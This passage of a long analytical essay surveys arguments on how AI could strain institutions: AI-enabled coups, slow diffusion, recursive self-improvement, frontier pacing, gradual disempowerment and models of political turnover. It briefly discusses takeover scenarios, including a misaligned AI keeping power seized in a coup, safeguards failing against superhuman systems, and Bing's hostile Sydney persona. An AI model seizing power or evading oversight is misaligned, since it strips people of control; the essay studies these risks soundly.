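Whether small steps can still help depends on how someone tries to seize power. An elected leader who dismantles checks and balances usually does it gradually, so speed matters less than the loss of leverage. A coup through the army requires the army to first adopt AI systems that can fight without people. That takes years of budgets and contracts, and lawmakers can attach conditions to each. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be built to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Such a rule would be an ordinary addition to military law, but it has to be in place before the weapons are. A private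 army would avoid the budget process, though it would need factories and land that are hard to hide.

The premise about replacement is also easier to satisfy than it seems, because plotters only need to replace enough soldiers that the refusal of the rest no longer matters. Nobody knows how many that is, so an army that was one-third automated might be safe or might already be past that point.

A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could very easily keep the power for itself.

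### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, in which people and organizations adopt those products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and much deeper changes in how people use software would come later.

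An AI model can improve within months, but a hospital, court or bank takes longer to adopt one because it has to test the product, train its staff, decide who is liable for errors and satisfy its regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in consequential areas like these to lag behind capability by decades. They also distrust the benchmarks that make progress look fast, because a high score on a test of a job's tasks is poor evidence that a system can do the job. On this view, institutions have much control over the pace of change, and they have decades to add rules and reinterpret old ones, as they did with earlier technologies. People would still have plenty of work, including controlling AI systems and deciding what to use them for.

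The reply also applies to AI that improves AI. In a passage that Asterisk quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that obstacles outside the technology slow both the development and the use of powerful AI, and that better engineering cannot remove them. A system needs experience of a job to learn to do it well, and it can gain that experience only as fast as real-world events allow.

Business surveys give some support to the view that change will be slower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

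Critics doubt that the past three years are a guide to what comes next. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this would not show that AI is a normal technology. Anything that grows exponentially has small effects early on, so both sides would have predicted the survey's results.

A more serious limit is that slow diffusion delays only changes that need many adopters. A coup needs only one army to adopt AI, and a takeover might need only one laboratory. AI companies are also the quickest adopters of their own products. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong reply to the claim that AI will transform the economy before lawmakers can react, but a much weaker one to warnings of a coup or takeover.

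In an exchange that Asterisk published, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland found a good deal of common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor, although Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) has a section on why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Both sides use "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They agree that until such systems exist, AI is a normal technology, and people whose tasks it takes over can probably switch to other tasks. They also agree that things would not be normal at all if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

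They disagree about whether that will happen. *AI 2027* presents it as more likely than not. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each two to four years later than his median when the scenario came out. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI solely in a laboratory, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

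Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can keep AI under control even if alignment stays unsolved, while *AI 2027* predicts that those safeguards will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Although *AI 2027* expects much faster change, both sides recommend many of the same small steps, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a ban on giving current AI control of critical systems. Both would also treat a secret burst of self-improvement as dangerous.

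### AI research by AI in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor tie their own view to self-improvement, so evidence about AI's role in AI research is a fair test of the speed argument's first premise. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code is only an input to research, and more of it may not mean more progress.

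Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August comes closer to supporting the argument. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The share of work AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up the whole. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

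Tests of AI's research skill give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. These results are hard to put on a common scale, and benchmark questions differ from the problems that come up in training a real model. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Studies disagree about the quality of AI's research ideas. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, while Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found in 2026 that AI was weak both at choosing ideas and at carrying them out.

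Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to accelerate by itself, with no additional researchers or chips. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1.*

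Each term is an elasticity, or a ratio of growth rates used as one, and measures how strongly one quantity responds to another in percentage terms. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The remaining term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

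The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is too high, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by 9% per index point. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

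This result depends on uncertain estimates. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate, and the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of a tenfold improvement per year. With the 2026 estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But research inputs have probably grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold, and the productivity figure comes from the staff's own impressions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) lists much lower estimates of AI's effect on productivity, including Kokotajlo's factor of 2 for coding, Ryan Greenblatt's 1.7 for AI research labor, and a range of 1.04 to 1.2 from a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which thought the range was too low. The evidence does not show which side of the threshold AI is on, though Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

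Crossing it would still not prove the speed argument. The loop requires only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, and these could accelerate while broader abilities and the economy did not. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and software. A computer can't check much of what courts and ministries do. But Cunningham and colleagues also warn that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. That could do lasting damage even if the acceleration soon ended.

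Forecasts are just as divided. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple its pace by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. These forecasts answer different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change in opinion. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Clark and Amodei both know unpublished results, and both have a commercial interest in public perceptions of AI's power. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he saw AI simply continuing to progress: "Maybe things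 will speed up; maybe it won't."

### Whether time can be bought

If institutions adapt too slowly, developers or governments could slow AI down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety work. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*,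 2026).

Anthropic postponed one training run but continued most of the work that leads to more capable systems. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, modeled the effect of this delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

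Waiting periods do more in the same model. Under such a rule, a company has to wait before it uses a new model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. The median delays are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
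|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, five months is less time than many legislatures need to pass one major law. That time would help most if lawmakers already had a bill drafted or officials could use an existing power.

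Lifland would therefore go much further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead lasts. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both positions depend on whether China would agree to a slowdown and whether each country could check that the other was complying.

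A slowdown also needs someone to enforce it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared outside monitors at the company to bank regulators, but Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

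A government can order a waiting period much faster than it can rebuild its tax system, labor law and courts, so a waiting period may be feasible even if institutions are too slow to make those larger changes in time. The government could use the months gained to start on them. Local opposition has already slowed the AI industry without any such plan. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress continues to depend on more computing power, the residents and councils who block those projects are also giving institutions more time to prepare, though institutions may not use it.

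## Arguments that institutions could keep adapting and still stop serving people

An institution could adapt to AI in a series of sensible steps and serve people a little less after each one, so slowing AI down to give legislatures and courts more time to adapt may not be enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most detailed case that institutions could decline in this way. Its argument doesn't depend on a coup, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that seeks power.

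### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues think that states and markets currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. A government needs productive taxpayers to raise revenue, and soldiers who will follow orders to have an army. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters even more than elections do. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

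In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labor's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most consumers have money to spend because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI that could do almost any cognitive task would leave workers few other jobs to move to. As their income fell, companies would have less reason to make what they want.

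This could happen without any company intending it. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for their staff but not for software. People who expect AI to take over an occupation also stop training for it, which makes that more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through shares or public payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Owning shares might not prevent either outcome. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

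The state depends on its citizens for taxes, security and running the legal system. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much of its reason to educate people and keep them productive. Automated police and soldiers might never refuse an order. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them. Governments would have good reasons for each change, such as cheaper administration, less corruption and keeping up with rival states.

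The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behavior in other companies' models. The episode did little harm. It shows that a pattern can spread through machines, but it doesn't show that machine culture could push human culture aside.

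The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to offset the economic losses, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state when the state no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation could also use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A loss in one area therefore makes it harder for people to repair losses in the others.

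The argument relies heavily on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who don't, which is plausible for a trading firm or an army. But a criminal court has no rival that could take over its cases, and a rich country could probably afford to keep human judges even if software were cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that restrictions on automation will be hard to maintain, because the more value a restriction gives up, the more people gain by getting around it. That worry applies less to judges than to companies, whose profits depend on cutting costs.

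Pensioners also complicate the argument. Most no longer work and none are likely to be drafted, yet governments find it hard to cut their benefits because pensioners vote. This suggests elections can protect people whose labor nobody needs. But pensioners live in states that still need their children's work, and human officials count their votes. Nobody knows whether elections would protect an entire population in the same position.

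### Drift and conversion with a bad ending

Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is drift, though they do not use the vocabulary of institutional change. An election law could stay unchanged while the government came to depend on AI for its revenue, advice and policing. Citizens would still vote, but their votes would have less influence on what the government does. American social programs drifted in a similar way.

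Other parts of the argument look like conversion. Officials could turn an oversight board that once questioned decisions into one that approves AI recommendations it cannot check. A ruler could reward obedience with a basic income that was introduced to protect people who had lost their jobs.

Gradual disempowerment differs from ordinary drift because it would also weaken the people who might organize against it. A union cannot threaten a strike if the employer doesn't need its members, and citizens cannot threaten a tax revolt if the government barely taxes them.

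This kind of break would be hard to notice, and checking whether an AI system is in charge would not help much. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. On that definition, a useful test is whether citizens can still get something from their government that it would rather not give.

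Kulveit and colleagues suggest more routine measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Legislative complexity is a weak signal by itself, because laws were growing more complex long before AI. None of these directly measures whether a government would still yield to its citizens.

### What oil-funded states suggest

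No state has yet replaced its citizens' work with AI, but some fund themselves with oil money instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite these "rentier states" as examples of governments that need their citizens less and listen to them less. Political scientists have tested for more than twenty years whether oil has that effect.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and several other factors. Ross found some support for three explanations, each with a close parallel in the argument about AI. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend freely, which reduces the demand for a say in politics. They can also spend more on internal security. And oil wealth can grow without moving people into the industrial and service jobs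 where they tend to gain the skills and organization to push for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in 2011. Countries that rely on oil may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and those differences could explain their lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800, and asked whether each became more authoritarian as it came to rely more on oil and other resources. They found no such pattern, and many of their tests suggested the opposite.

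Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period hid a change. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took control of it, and oil hindered transitions to democracy only after that. Kevin Tsui's 2011 study avoided part of the original problem by using the timing and size of oil discoveries, which governments control less than they control production. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

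Together, these studies make it fairly likely that oil income has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. They offer much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it discovered North Sea oil, and it still is. The effect on established democracies matters more to an American or German reader, but the oil data provide little evidence about it either way.

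The comparison probably understates the danger from AI in one respect. Oil replaces taxes, but a government with oil still needs soldiers, clerks, teachers and engineers. Norway's government also kept taxing its citizens. AI could reduce all of these needs at once, which oil has not done.

The comparison with oil may overstate the danger in another respect. Governments usually own the oil under their territory, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems, and most countries host none of those companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, a government becomes independent of its citizens only when it captures the income itself. A country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI might end up with weaker citizens and a poorer government. Its rulers would have no equivalent of oil money to buy loyalty with, though they might come to depend on the foreign companies instead.

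### Other ways to lose an institution from within

In gradual disempowerment, a system runs smoothly without serving people, whereas *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes one that collapses. Kulveit and colleagues quote its description of AI-induced threats that accumulate and wear down a society's resilience "until a triggering event results in irreversible collapse." According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario include manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

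Several harms could together overwhelm a country's institutions, even if none is catastrophic alone and nobody has lost bargaining power first. For example, a country might survive a wave of AI fraud but lose trust in its banks and courts, and then fail to cope with a cyberattack it would once have handled. Spare capacity and quick repairs would help against this, but would do little about a government that had stopped needing its citizens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the protection against gradual loss of control has to come after AI's release, from managing how society adopts it and providing for people's needs.

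Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI damages organizations from within. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They describe three kinds of harm. AI erodes expertise, because people who hand over a task stop practicing it and teaching it to their successors. It cuts decisions short by removing the moments when somebody might stop and object. It also isolates people, who no longer have to work through disagreements with colleagues.

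To illustrate the second harm, Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer billed $100,000 by a tax agency that cannot explain how its AI system calculated the figure but assumes it is correct. Without an explanation, the taxpayer has no reasoning to contest and officials have none to reconsider. They also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided not to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. In their view, an AI system in his place would have had nothing at stake and no impulse to defy procedure.

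Some of Hartzog and Silbey's case depends on AI being unreliable and unable to produce original ideas, and that part has quickly become outdated. Their argument about practice holds up better, because the more reliable an AI system is, the less often anyone has a reason to do the work without it, so skills could fade faster as AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI good enough to replace people, whereas the mechanisms Hartzog and Silbey describe can start with mediocre AI that managers believe is good enough.

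In an April 2026 review for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz reports that Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that this argument compares AI with institutions as they ought to work. A person who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help, so AI may make the courts more accessible to that person. This is a good reply to the claim that AI damages institutions wherever people use it. It does not address the worry about expertise, because a court can serve more people this year and still train fewer of the lawyers it will need in twenty years.

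Horwitz adds that the decline began before AI. As an example, he cites the *New York Times* reporters who protested in 2020 against the opinion editor, although they had no authority over him, and says the publisher gave in. He suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline already under way. If he is right, restricting AI would slow the damage without stopping it.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require anyone to act with bad intent. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), however, the Oxford economist Carvalho describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which a small elite stands to gain from the change and acts on that interest. Governments desperate for growth give AI companies lighter rules, and the companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. They could then put pressure on a country by cutting off its access to AI, which Carvalho compares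 to a national strike.

He argues that once AI and robots could do most work, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He notes that rich countries built their welfare states partly to head off socialist revolution. That history supports the idea that workers won protection because others needed or feared them.

Carvalho also expects people to invest less in their own skills as AI overtakes them, which could make human productivity collapse. The economy might shrink in his scenario, while Kulveit and colleagues think it could boom. Cheap, widely available AI would prevent only the concentration of business power, because his other two mechanisms don't depend on a few companies staying ahead.

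In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider the danger that the state becomes too weak, which the other accounts mostly leave out. They borrow the term "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society balance each other. AI could push a country toward a "despotic Leviathan" by strengthening surveillance, or toward an "absent Leviathan" by giving private groups so much capability that the state loses its authority.

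Bullock and colleagues trace these dangers through individual officials' decisions, the structure of government agencies and the ways citizens influence government. Policy is harder because a remedy for one danger may worsen the other. For example, giving the police stronger AI might stop armed groups from defying the courts, but it might also help a president defy them. They therefore recommend combining AI with meaningful human oversight, technologies that protect privacy and new forms of citizen participation.

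Because the mechanisms differ, different observations would count against each account.

| Account | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Citizens keep winning concessions from a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Societies recover from repeated AI-related shocks as fully as they did from the first. |
| Hartzog and Silbey | Courts that use AI heavily for many years still produce skilled people who challenge bad decisions. |
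| Carvalho | Elites keep paying for schools and welfare after AI has replaced most workers. |
| Bullock and colleagues | Citizens and the state gain power from AI at a similar rate. |

Only the evidence about courts could be available soon. Most of the other observations require much more automation than any country has today, and by the time one reaches that level, it might be too late to act on the findings.

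### Protest, conflict and reversal

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He focuses on two accounts, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues. In his reading, both include only positive feedback, in which one loss leads to more, and omit negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that limits it. He attributes this omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

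People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may act before many jobs are lost. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of a similar reaction in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data and union demands for limits on AI. The workers affected this time are often highly skilled, so they may be better able to organize.

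He imagines AI causing a conflict between two blocs. "AI loyalists" would include people whose income depends on the industry and perhaps people attached to AI companions. Their opponents would include people who had lost work or who resented machines telling them what to do. Psychologists call this resentment reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent," as Kulveit and colleagues put it. He expects countries to follow several paths, some of which may reverse. The European Union's labor protections might soften the loss of jobs, and China's Communist Party can restrict AI for its own reasons. Early choices can then last a long time, as with the 1846 British law that settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks.

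His main proposal is to distinguish the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold at which AI development takes off, from what he calls a social singularity, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of powerful AI. The social singularity could come first. If enough people acted on the fear of losing control, they might slow or redirect AI and keep the prediction from coming true.

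Jedlička calls such an upheaval plausible, but he doesn't say when it would happen or who would win. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He shows that the gradual accounts are incomplete but not that they are wrong, and he accepts that events might follow them for a long time before any unrest interrupted them. He also accepts that his framework is not a complete predictive model.

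Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They call revolution a last resort that people have always had, and argue that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. They also expect AI's influence on culture to make it harder for people to coordinate. They propose limits on AI's role, higher taxes on its profits and stronger democratic procedures, which suggests they don't think decline is inevitable, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

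A possible reply to the point about different countries is that competition tends to make their paths converge. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. People in some countries would still keep their power for a while, so disempowerment might be less uniform than the paper suggests.

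The machine breakers are a weak precedent for Jedlička's case. He concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and power looms spread anyway. Local opposition to data centers is better evidence for negative feedback, since it has already led companies to cancel projects. Residents can still vote out a council or delay a permit, even if no employer depends on them.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Protest, strikes and elections all rely on leverage, which Kulveit and colleagues predict AI will gradually remove. If people react while companies and governments still need them, Jedlička's negative feedback could work. Hollywood's writers still had leverage in 2023, because studios could not yet make their shows without them. They went on strike, partly over AI, and won contractual limits on how studios could use it.

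## What formal models and experiments with AI agents show

Whether people react in time depends partly on how much changes between one revision of a rule and the next. If a quantity that the rule depends on doubles every *d* months, and lawmakers revise the rule every *T* months, the quantity grows between revisions by a factor of

*2^(T/d).*

Two trends give a fast and a slower value for *d*. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency with which AI models choose experiments in AI research had doubled every three months since December 2025. Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Amending a major law in eight months would be quick, while taking two years would be unremarkable.

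| Time between revisions | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 6.3 times |

Only the ratio of the two intervals matters, so revising a rule three times as often helps as much as slowing growth to a third of its rate. Revising the rule every year instead of every two years would cut the largest figure in the table from 256 to 16.

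That largest figure is a poor forecast, because it extrapolates a trend of less than a year over two years. *TasteVal* puts the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 2.3 times the efficiency of human experts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks were also easy to check, unlike many research problems.

Growth in capability is also different from growth in harm. A model that needs half as many experiments does not do twice as much damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and stop them. Neither has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap does not prove control is inadequate, since the safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

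The calculation matters most for rules that contain a fixed number. Suppose a law requires companies to report when they buy more than a set amount of computing power in a quarter. A company that bought a sixth of that amount when the law passed, and whose purchases grew with the market, would have to report within two years. The law would then cover many more companies than legislators intended. Rules that depend on human effort without stating it are also vulnerable. For example, a planning process may let anyone file objections because few people will write long ones.

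Other rules avoid this problem. Liability for damage adjusts automatically because the owner of a more harmful system pays more, up to the limit of the owner's money. Legislators can let an agency update a threshold without a new statute. A requirement that a judge sign every prison sentence doesn't depend on a quantity that grows, though the judge might start signing without reading.

### Checks that a later government inherits

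An institution can also run into trouble by adapting promptly and in good faith. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that starts using AI in its offices, sets up careful checks on its use, and then loses power to someone who wants to escape democratic control.

The checks are necessary because language models give uncertain answers. A ministry can't defend a refusal in court by saying a model scored the application at 0.62. It needs cutoffs, standard reasons and records, which together separate actions that pass review from actions that get flagged. Peterson calls this boundary the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to training AI to behave as people intend.

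The model has three stages. First, lawmakers set safeguards, such as who may use the system and how quickly courts can reverse a decision. Then agencies, under pressure to cut costs and delays, decide how much of their work to send through AI review and how far to codify that review, or make it standard and repeatable. Sending more work through AI review forces them to codify more, because unclear cases need human reviewers and agencies have a limited number of them. Finally, a new executive takes office and inherits these safeguards and the review system.

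An autocratic executive can break the law openly or work within legal procedure. Peterson's example of the second method is an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. With human staff, the executive has to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively, and some will refuse, leak or give contradictory reasons. With AI review, loyal officials can redraft each action until it passes, and the system generates a plausible justification every time. As in the argument about AI-enabled coups, replacing staff with software removes people who could have refused.

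In the simplest version of the model, the executive's chance of finding at least one damaging action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter is

*1 − e^−(b + k × scale × codification).*

Scale is the share of official decisions that go through AI review, and codification runs from 0 to 1. The term *b* is the vulnerability that exists without AI review, and *k* measures how much a standardized review helps someone trying to exploit it. Stronger safeguards lower both. The chance exceeds a chosen level of concern *p* when

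*b + k × scale × codification > −ln(1 − p).*

Peterson doesn't estimate any of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. If *b* is 0.1, *k* is 1.5 and codification is 0.8, the executive's chance passes 50% once the agency sends more than about 49% of its decisions through the review. If better safeguards halved *k*, the agency could send about 99% before the chance reached 50%. The chance rises smoothly, with no jump at 50%, so somebody has to choose which level is worrying.

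Codification also deters open abuse, since records make violations easier to spot and reverse. Peterson argues that this benefit shrinks with each round. Early rules stop blatant violations, while later ones mostly add paperwork. Meanwhile, each round makes the review more predictable for insiders. Further codification raises the total risk when

*k × scale × (1 − chance that open abuse succeeds)*

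is larger than the fall in that chance from the same small addition of codification.

The table continues the invented example, with 70% of decisions going through AI review. The assumed chance that open abuse succeeds is 60% × *e^(−3 × codification)*, so it starts at 60% without codification and falls as codification increases.

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the procedure succeeds | At least one succeeds |
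|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.28 | 26% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 61% | 63% |
| 1 | 3% | 68% | 69% |

Under these assumptions, the risk from an autocratic successor is lowest at a codification of about 0.28, and a fully codified agency is slightly riskier than one with no codification. Other assumed values would move or remove this minimum. Peterson also accepts that codification might settle enough contested cases to leave less to exploit, which could cancel the effect. The model shows that more checks can make an agency easier to abuse, but not that any real agency has reached that point.

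Peterson's model suggests which kinds of checks are safer. In the model, records that help outside overseers only lower the risk, while standardization that helps insiders only raises it. A government could therefore keep full logs for auditors and courts, limit how many drafts an official may test, separate the people who test drafts from those who carry out decisions, and make reversals quick.

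A later democratic government may still leave much of the danger in place. Suppose a budget crisis pushed the agency past the threshold. Once the crisis ends, the government can make the review less uniform, but this costs money, and more for larger systems. If the last steps back to safety cost more than they are worth, a sensible government stops before taking them. Peterson writes that the political benefit of repair falls as the work proceeds, but under the paper's formula it rises, because a small repair barely helps while abuse is still very likely to succeed. The result still holds if repair is expensive enough, but the formula also implies that a half-finished repair may achieve little.

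Peterson's account seems to contradict Mahoney and Thelen, who argue that ambiguous rules leave openings for change and expect conversion where officials have plenty of discretion. Peterson describes conversion where ordinary officials have hardly any discretion.

The two accounts are compatible, however, because Peterson's model still depends on ambiguity. The law stays vague about a set of contested cases, and the executive exploits that vagueness. Only the review procedure is precise, so the executive can predict which readings will pass. Many officials and judges applied the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and could interpret it differently, whereas in Peterson's model whoever controls the procedure does most of the interpreting.

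### Short-term allies and long-term power

*A theory of political divergence and gradual institutional change*, by Yang, models how small choices add up over centuries, whereas Peterson follows a single change of government. Yang's rulers survive by allying with powerful nobles or with weaker groups against the nobles. Each choice solves an immediate problem and also shifts the balance of power that later rulers face. Some institutions perpetuate themselves this way, while others gradually strengthen groups that may later challenge the regime.

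Yang compares some institutions to an inheritance tax on political power. A duke's eldest son usually became the next duke, but a Chinese minister's son had to prepare for a highly competitive examination, and the sons of Mamluk generals generally could not become Mamluks. The Chinese and Mamluk systems brought in new people and kept powerful families from monopolizing authority. Such differences also help explain why a shock that one society absorbs can set off a chain reaction in another.

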